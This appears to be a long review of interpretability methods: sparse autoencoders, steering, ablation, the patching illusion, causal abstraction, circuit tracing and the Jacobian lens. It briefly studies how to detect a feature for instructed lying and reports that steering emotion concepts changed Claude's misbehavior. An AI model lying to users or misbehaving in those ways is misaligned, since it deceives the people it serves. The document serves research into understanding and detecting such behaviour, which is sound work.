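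Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to an activation's distance from learned points, and it found concepts that the other designs missed. A concept may therefore be missing from an SAE's features because of that SAE's design. SpaDE isn't the best choice for every purpose, though. When Cao and colleagues used their eight SAE types to detect illegal moves in Othello from how far the features' values changed between turns, a gated SAE did best, with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the original activations.

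### A definition of a world model

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT's representation of the board as a "world model", but they use the term in different ways. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experiments can test. The definition covers only the state of the world, not the ability to simulate what actions would do.

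Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the input that the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network up to some layer. The activation is then f₁(α(*w*)). The layer contains a world model if there are simple functions φ and g such that

φ(*w*) = g(f₁(α(*w*)))

Here φ extracts a simplified description of the world, and g reads the same description from the activation. In Othello, φ gives the state of the board and g is a linear probe. Both must be simple, since a sufficiently complicated g could compute the description itself rather than read it from the activation. In practice the two descriptions only have to agree approximately.

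Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned if no comparably simple function could compute the description directly from the input. It is emergent if no such function could compute the description from the output, which rules out tasks that already amount to producing it. It is causal if changing it has predictable effects on some aspect of the output.

In Othello, these conditions distinguish properties that a probe does not. Whether a square is occupied can be read linearly from the list of moves, because a disc never leaves the board, so the model's representation of empty squares does not count as learned in this sense. Whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" depends on how the moves interact. The random-network control supports the claim that the model learned to represent this property, and the edits to single squares show that the representation is causal.

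The definition deliberately concerns the inside of the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues test behavior. Good behavior does not establish a representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a look-up table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would not be helpful. But a representation also needs testing on unusual sequences, as the championship version of Othello-GPT shows, so the two approaches complement each other.

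### From board squares to honesty

The Othello experiments show that predicting the next token can lead a network to represent and use something that isn't given directly in its input. This makes similar representations in large language models more plausible. But the experiments don't establish how accurately a particular feature represents honesty, because several things that made them decisive are missing in that case.

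Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that properties such as "is socially toxic" are hard to formalize as a function φ that gives the correct answer, so researchers have to rely on human labels. Honesty is even harder to label, because a false statement is a lie rather than a mistake only if the speaker does not believe it. The correct label for a model's statement therefore depends partly on what the model itself represents, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. By contrast, a researcher can label an Othello board without interpreting any activations.

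Interventions are also harder to judge without a known correct output. Changing one disc in a model's representation of an Othello board determines exactly which moves should be legal, so any other prediction is an error. But if strengthening an "honesty" feature makes a model blunter or more willing to admit uncertainty, someone has to decide whether it has become more honest or has only adopted a style that people associate with honesty.

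Even the shape of the representation is unclear for a concept like honesty, which might correspond to one direction, several related ones or different representations in different situations. Researchers could find the line-length curve because they could arrange activations by a known number. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this approach becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrize. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for local world models, which hold only in some contexts, and speculate that these may be the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

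Researchers can still create narrow cases in which they know the relevant facts. For example, they could tell a model the color of a hidden card and instruct it to report a different color, then compare this with a case in which they tell it the wrong color and ask for an honest answer. Both replies would be false, but only the first would contradict what the model was told. By the logic of the compression and distinction tests, a feature for lying should respond in the same way to different wordings of the first case and should not respond to the second. This result would support calling it a lying feature for instructed lies about cards. Researchers would have to test separately whether it also responds when a model misleads someone without being told to.

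## Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature can match a concept perfectly without affecting anything the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. Except in board games, no rules determine what the output should be after a change, so the conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers changed the feature.

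### Ablation, steering and patching

The three common interventions all add to the activation x some multiple of a direction v of length 1.

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Ablation | x − (v · x)v |
| Steering | x + αv |
| Patching | x + (v · x′ − v · x)v |

Ablation removes the activation's component along v. Steering adds v, scaled by a strength α that the researcher chooses. Patching replaces the component along v with the one from another input's activation, x′.

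For dictionary features, researchers often clamp the strength to a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the procedure, which comes from Templeton and colleagues. The SAE encodes the activation, the researcher sets feature i to the strength α, and the decoder rebuilds the activation. The researcher then adds back the remainder that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder only adds directions together, the result is

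x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Setting α to zero ablates the feature, which differs from removing everything along its direction. In the color example, red and green at strength 1 give the point (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting red at strength 1 leaves (−0.5, 0.87), which is exactly green. Removing everything along the red direction leaves (0, 0.87), where the reading for green is 0.75 instead of 1 because the two directions overlap.

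If ablating v makes the model worse at a task, its performance on those inputs depended on something along v. If steering along v changes the output, v can influence the output. Patching tests whether a difference between two inputs affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with part of its activation taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", that part of the activation can change which city it names.

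None of these results alone establishes what v represents. For example, ablating a direction that carries information about grammar could also make a model worse at naming cities.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed activation. When they asked the model about its physical form, it responded that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Without the change, it responded that it had no physical form.

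The researchers had named the feature after the texts that activated it, and the name also predicted how changing the feature would affect the output. This is evidence that the texts had not misled them. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because none of the texts they examined activated it nearly as strongly as the researchers did. One striking case is also little evidence of how often a feature's name predicts its effect.

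### Steering with 500 feature names

The steering half of AxBench tested this with the same 500 descriptions per layer as the detection tests. Wu and colleagues tried to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. They used ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths, chose the best strength on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

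A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method cannot succeed by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction. The table compares average steering scores with the detection results from the other half of the benchmark.

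| Method | Steering score | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Dictionary feature that has the description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
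| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing dictionary features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor for producing it.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength s lies along (1, 0), and an unrelated property of strength n lies along (1, 1). The activation is then (s + n, n). The best probe direction is (1, −1), because its dot product with the activation is s. But adding (1, −1) to the activation adds 2 to the concept's strength and subtracts 1 from the unrelated property's. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE's decoder directions, not its encoder weights, as its representations of concepts.

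Prompting has an unfair advantage in this comparison because developers train models to follow instructions. The described features' low score is more relevant than their rank to whether features are meaningful, because it shows that many descriptions did not predict what the features would do.

### Choosing features by their effects

Part of the problem was how researchers chose the features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model toward particular tokens. For each feature, they project its decoder direction onto the vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list.

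The output score comes from a small steering experiment. Arad and colleagues strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the predictions for the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is how much the intervention increases P. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model's layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

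One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Discarding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580. The scores before selection were already higher than the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same layers, so selection explains only part of the improvement over their results. The averages after selection cover only the concepts whose features had an output score of at least 0.1.

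Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels instead. They matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. The features performed well even when the researchers left out the output score and relied mainly on how well each feature matched a tag. A good match with human labels can thus help predict a feature's effect, although the AxBench results show that it does not always.

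Ranking features one at a time can still miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features whose directions are similar to the direction of a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well. This suggests that when a concept has split into narrower features, researchers should include those too.

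A feature can steer poorly even if its name is right. If a feature represents the current word being "primary", strengthening it should make "school" more likely to come next, and it did. AxBench would still count this as a failure, because it scores features on whether they make the model talk about the named concept.

Steering can change a model's decisions as well as its wording. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude in which steering changed the model's preferences and its misbehavior. To establish that an emotion concept normally contributes to misbehavior, researchers would also need to show that it is active beforehand and that removing it at its usual strength makes the misbehavior less common. Steering alone also cannot show whether the concept refers to the model, the user or a character in a story, or whether the model feels anything.

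### Activations outside their normal range

Strong steering can produce activations that no ordinary input would. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 5), where a is the strength of a feature that normally stays between 0 and 3. The neuron outputs 0 in normal use. If a researcher sets the feature to 10, the neuron outputs 5 and may change the model's answer through a connection that has no effect on ordinary inputs.

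Strong steering also damages the output. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the model follow instructions less well, whichever steering method was tested. At the earlier layers, increasing the strength made answers include the concept more often at first, then less often. The "hair" feature that produced a coherent sentence at moderate strength made the model repeat "hair" at high strength. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more suitable for research than for products.

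Ablation can have the same problem. If a feature's value always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero produces an unusual activation, and a large effect may come from that as much as from the missing information.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. Suppose one attention head contributes *a* to the correct answer and a later head contributes ReLU(1 − *a*). Normally *a* is 1, so the second head contributes nothing. If a researcher ablates the first head, the second contributes 1 and the total stays the same. The researcher has to ablate both heads to see that the model was relying on the first.

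A 2023 study by Thomas McGrath and others, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some components of large language models can compensate when others are ablated. In GPT-2, for example, some attention heads copy names to the output, and other heads act as backups for them. If ablating a feature has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use it. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the immediate effect on the components that read the feature, or by ablating likely backups at the same time.

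### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues show that patching can create an activation that no input produces, even though each new value comes from a real input. As a result, patching can make an unused direction look important.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later component uses it. The second affects the output but is 0 for every input. The model therefore does not use the concept at this point.

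Now patch the value from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) along the diagonal direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The original value along v is 1/√2 and the new one is −1/√2, so the change is

−√2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (−1, −1)

and the result is (0, −1). The second coordinate has changed, so the output changes too. Other patches between the same two activations have no effect:

| What the patch replaces | Result | Value that later components read |
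|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Value along the diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal correlates with the concept because of the first coordinate and affects the output because of the second. A researcher who tested only the diagonal might conclude that it represents the concept and that the model uses it.

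MLP layers offer many opportunities for this mistake. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each MLP turns 3,072 neuron outputs into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Activations can still vary along those dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task where GPT-2 Small must name Mary, not John, as the person who receives the book. According to earlier research, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect, to get one direction in this MLP's neuron activations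 and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

To measure the effect, they compared the model's scores for the two names before it converts them to probabilities. The correct name normally leads by about 3.5, which means that the model considers it about 33 times as likely. The measure is

decrease = 1 − (lead after patching / lead before patching)

A decrease of 100% removes the lead, and a larger one reverses it.

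| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Value along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Value along only the part that relevant later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that cannot influence the output. Replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the same search method can also find directions the model uses.

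The researchers tested the directions on new names, places and sentence templates, so the illusion was not just a result of overfitting. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along trained directions made the model give the wrong object for a fact, such as the wrong city for a landmark, but replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. This may explain why a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored there. The edit may work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

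### Whether it is really an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these effects occur but object to calling them illusions. Activations vary in many directions across inputs, and there is no reason why this variation should avoid directions that have no effect on the next layer. A good direction may therefore have a part that cannot affect the output.

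They illustrate this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues used. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as truly carrying the signal and the diagonal direction across the first two as the illusion. Patching along either direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5.

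The disputed test removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. For the third unit, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that both sides consider genuine.

However, the patching formula assumes that the remainder has length 1, and their calculation does not rescale it. With rescaling, patching gives the full 5. But the diagonal then passes the test too, because only one direction can affect the output when the output is a single number. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer gives an equivalent description in which the diagonal carries the signal.

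The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the lead is important. They acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two representations of the name order whose effects normally cancel, but they consider it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

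Whichever interpretation is right, replacing the whole MLP activation did not weaken the model's preference, so this layer as a whole was not helping the model use the name order on ordinary inputs. The trained direction can affect the answer, but this result does not justify calling it the model's representation of that order.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching is more informative when its result can be compared with the prediction of an explicit algorithm. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They set a variable in the algorithm to the value it has for another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

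For example, when the task is to compare two pairs, researchers could copy B₂, the variable for whether the second pair matches, from an input where it is "same" into one where it is "different". This reverses the algorithm's answer, and copying the corresponding part of the network's activation should reverse the network's answer too.

The matching part may not be a group of neurons, so researchers apply an invertible function φ to the activation, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from the other input, and then apply the inverse of φ. If φ is a rotation, this is the same as patching along several directions at once. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows φ to be nonlinear and arbitrarily complicated.

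Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the method trivial. With no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under a few further conditions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
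- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

The second condition explains much of the result. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map φ can implement the algorithm in the network's place by working like a look-up table. It can identify the input, assign each variable the value the algorithm requires, and convert the edited values into an activation that produces the required answer.

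The problem also appeared in experiments where the researchers trained the maps. On the pair-comparison task, a nonlinear map achieved more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialized Pythia models. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn this task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training.

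### Which maps to allow

One restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance but sometimes exceeded it, so a linear map may also learn part of the task itself. Geiger and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a variable of this kind nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. Circular representations of weekdays are not a counterexample, because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle.

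Another option is to report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Probes have a similar problem, since a more powerful classifier can learn the labels by itself. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers studying probes never agreed on how to balance accuracy against complexity.

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalization. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map allows control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs not used to find the map. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps failed this test on sentences with new names.

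However, the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear and worked with new names, so linearity and generalization don't rule out the patching illusion. Researchers also need to check whether the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs.

### What a convincing intervention controls for

A convincing experiment meets most of these conditions:

- The researchers choose the feature's name before the experiment and state what change in the output it predicts. They also test competing names that predict something else.
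- The effect appears at strengths that the feature reaches on ordinary inputs, and the researchers report how it varies with strength.
- Changing a random direction by the same amount does not have a similar effect.
- Other properties of the activation, and the model's performance on unrelated tasks, stay roughly the same. Harding's test for use includes the first of these requirements.
- Adding the feature and removing it have opposite effects. If removal does nothing, the researchers check whether other components have compensated.
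- For a patch along one direction, the researchers also replace the whole activation and remove the part of the direction that later components cannot read.
- The same search, applied to a network with random weights, does not find an equally good feature or algorithm.
- The result holds for new inputs that differ in more than wording, and the map from the network to the algorithm is simple enough that it could not have solved the task itself.

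## Whether later components read the feature

An intervention can show that a feature affects the output without showing how. To find out whether a network uses a feature to represent its supposed content, researchers look for the components that read it and examine what they compute from it. If a feature represents cars, these components should use it in a way that makes sense for cars.

### The car hidden among dog neurons

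In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that was for years the standard example of superposition. A neuron in one layer detects cars, and its signal spreads to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. The researchers concluded that the network was storing the car as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

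Suppose neuron A fires at strength 1 for one kind of dog, neuron B fires at strength 1 for another kind, and both fire at strength 1 for a car. A later neuron can recover the car by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog alone. It makes a mistake only when both kinds of dog are in the picture. If the network encodes cars this way, some later neuron must combine the dog neurons to single out the car.

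Cammarata reanalyzed the circuit and reported in 2026 that no later neuron reads such a combination. According to a Chinese news account of the essay, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, AI agents traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is left-right symmetric. This is true of many dog photographs and of a car seen from the front. The neurons then send their signal to both car and dog classification circuits.

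The original name came from synthetic images that an optimizer had adjusted to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the optimizer kept producing images of dogs. The name "dog" therefore described the strongest triggers the optimizer could find.

Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and its claim that nothing reads the hidden car depends on how thorough the search was. The essay removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. However, it does not rule out other networks hiding features in this way. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting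 but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

Cammarata also tested what happens when neurons are scarce, which is when superposition should be most useful. 高 reports that Cammarata shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No residual stream runs past this layer, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. One covered curves and rings, and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This counts against the idea that a crowded layer must mix unrelated things. However, later neurons could still decode a combination of neurons that are each easy to name, so researchers would have to check the later neurons too.

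### Circuit tracing

Following every connection in a language model by hand is impractical. In March 2025, Anthropic published an automated method, circuit tracing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in one paper, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The method starts with a replacement model, in which transcoder features take the place of the MLP neurons. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

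To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the remaining differences. They copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run. They also add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are now constants, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

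contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the earlier feature's strength, and wₛₜ measures how strongly the direction that feature writes reaches the later feature's input weights. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the input tokens through the features to the output. The researchers remove the weakest parts and group features with similar meanings.

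Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.0 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.6 from error terms. About 21% of its input then comes from the error terms, which have no description. No arrows in the graph lead into an error term, so the trace stops there.

The best-known graph is for a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

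If later features use the "Texas" features to determine which state's capital to give, replacing them with another state's features should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", although features for places outside the United States sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

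The researchers made these changes in the original model. This matters because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer through different steps. The correct answer also differed for each place, so the result is stronger evidence about the features' content than a single successful edit would be. A feature that merely disrupted "Austin" would not have produced the correct capitals.

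Lindsey and colleagues reported that their circuit-tracing graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are therefore not a random sample. A graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run.

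*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces both the attention and the MLPs in GPT-2, using separate transcoders for queries and keys. About 10 to 20 features are active per token. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so when both are sums of features, the score can be split into contributions from pairs of features. A researcher can then investigate which pairs made a head attend from one word to another. Other groups, including Arora et al. and Tigges et al., trace circuits through neurons instead.

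### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while the Jacobian lens is used to find directions that later layers read in a similar way across many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small change to the activation at one token position spreads through the remaining layers and slightly changes the final activations there and at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, with an entry for each pair of coordinates. The lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

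J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever the concept is doing in that text. Averaging keeps the general tendency. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each vocabulary token, and "norm" is the usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W J(ℓ) is a direction in activation space, called the J-lens vector for its token.

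An older method, the logit lens, applies W without J(ℓ), as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained to predict the model's output. On prompts with a hidden intermediate step, it tends to produce the final answer instead of that step.

Including later positions matters because models often retrieve information before they use it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, is a set of responses that Anthropic invited. In it, Nanda gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next. Many later computations might use the sport, so it would be efficient for them all to read it from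 the same direction. The lens could miss a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads, because that concept might not use the shared direction.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so some combination of them can match almost any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The part of an activation inside the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

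To swap two concepts, the researchers work out how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. Suppose an activation is

3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + rest

where "rest" is perpendicular to both vectors. After the swap it is

0.5 × spider + 3 × ant + rest

Exchanging the amounts of the two vectors changes the activation h to h + V(σ(c) − c), where V has the vectors as its columns, c contains their amounts in h, and σ swaps those amounts. The amounts are computed with the pseudoinverse of V because separate dot products would double-count the overlap between the vectors.

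### What the model reports

In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which the model then said. When they swapped the soccer and rugby vectors, the model said "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories, using targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

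They then compared the J-lens vectors with ordinary concept vectors. To make each concept vector, they prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before its response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. Every change had the same overall size.

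| What the swap used | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% of trials |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | about 93% | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also passed through the J-space. The effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values.

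Some of this advantage is built in, since the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the words the model produces. But the result is still a reason for caution about concept vectors, because nearly everything that distinguished one concept's activations from the others' had little effect on which concept the model named.

J-lens vectors do more than force a word into the output. In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" vector while it read the user's message. The model produced the word "lightning" only when it had to name the thought.

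### Steps the model does not write down

A J-lens vector is more informative when it changes an answer that does not contain the word it stands for. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers "8". "Spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the expected new answer first in 70% of trials after the swap, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

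The "spider" vector might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap might work by inserting the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which is expected if the model uses the hidden step to compute the answer.

They also made a separate vector for each hidden step by averaging activations over other prompts that implied that step. Across 90 questions, swapping the part of this vector inside the J-space produced the expected answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the J-lens amounts fixed. These vectors did not come from the lens, so the result does not depend on choosing a direction by its effect on the model's output, although the lens still determined how they split each vector.

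The researchers applied the same swap to several questions to test whether different circuits read the same vector. After a swap from France to China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They tried four questions for each of four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that do not match the vectors for number words.

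### A Spanish passage with a French label

The same information can reach different parts of a model in different forms. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, followed by various tasks. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the results were:

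| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an inserted French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

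The first four answers are all correct for French, so the circuits behind them used the swapped vector as the name of the passage's language. In the last task, the model still detected the change of language. It would have failed if it had compared the inserted sentence with that name, because both would have been French. Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question switched in essentially every trial, while continuing the text and detecting a change of language were largely unaffected.

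"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. A researcher who read only the lens would have had no reason to think the model used "Spanish" in only some of them.

The model must therefore have had another source of information about the language, which the experiment does not identify. The researchers changed only the question's tokens, so attention heads could still take this information from the passage or from directions outside the J-space.

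A clearer case involves the number of characters in a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve in activation space to decide when to start a new line. In the newer experiment, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued fixed-width text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages.

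A network can thus have several vehicles for one property, each read by its own later components. After the language swap, one vehicle wrongly represents the passage as French, while whatever guides the continuation is still correct. There is therefore no single answer to whether "the model" represents the passage as French, and a claim that a network uses a feature has to name the task, as Harding's test does. Yetman's demand that a representation should help to explain behavior across many tasks still makes sense, since the swapped vector explains several answers, but the range of tasks is limited, and researchers must find those limits by experiment.

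An ablation also shows only whether the model uses a feature for the task being tested. Removing "Spanish" from the J-space does not stop the model from continuing the passage, which shows that it does not use the language's name for that task, although it does use the name when asked for the word for "hello".

### How widely later weights read these vectors

Swaps reveal consumers one task at a time. The model's weights give a broader view. For a direction v of length 1, the researchers measured how strongly the next MLP responds to it:

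gain(v) = length of the MLP's output for v / typical length for a random direction

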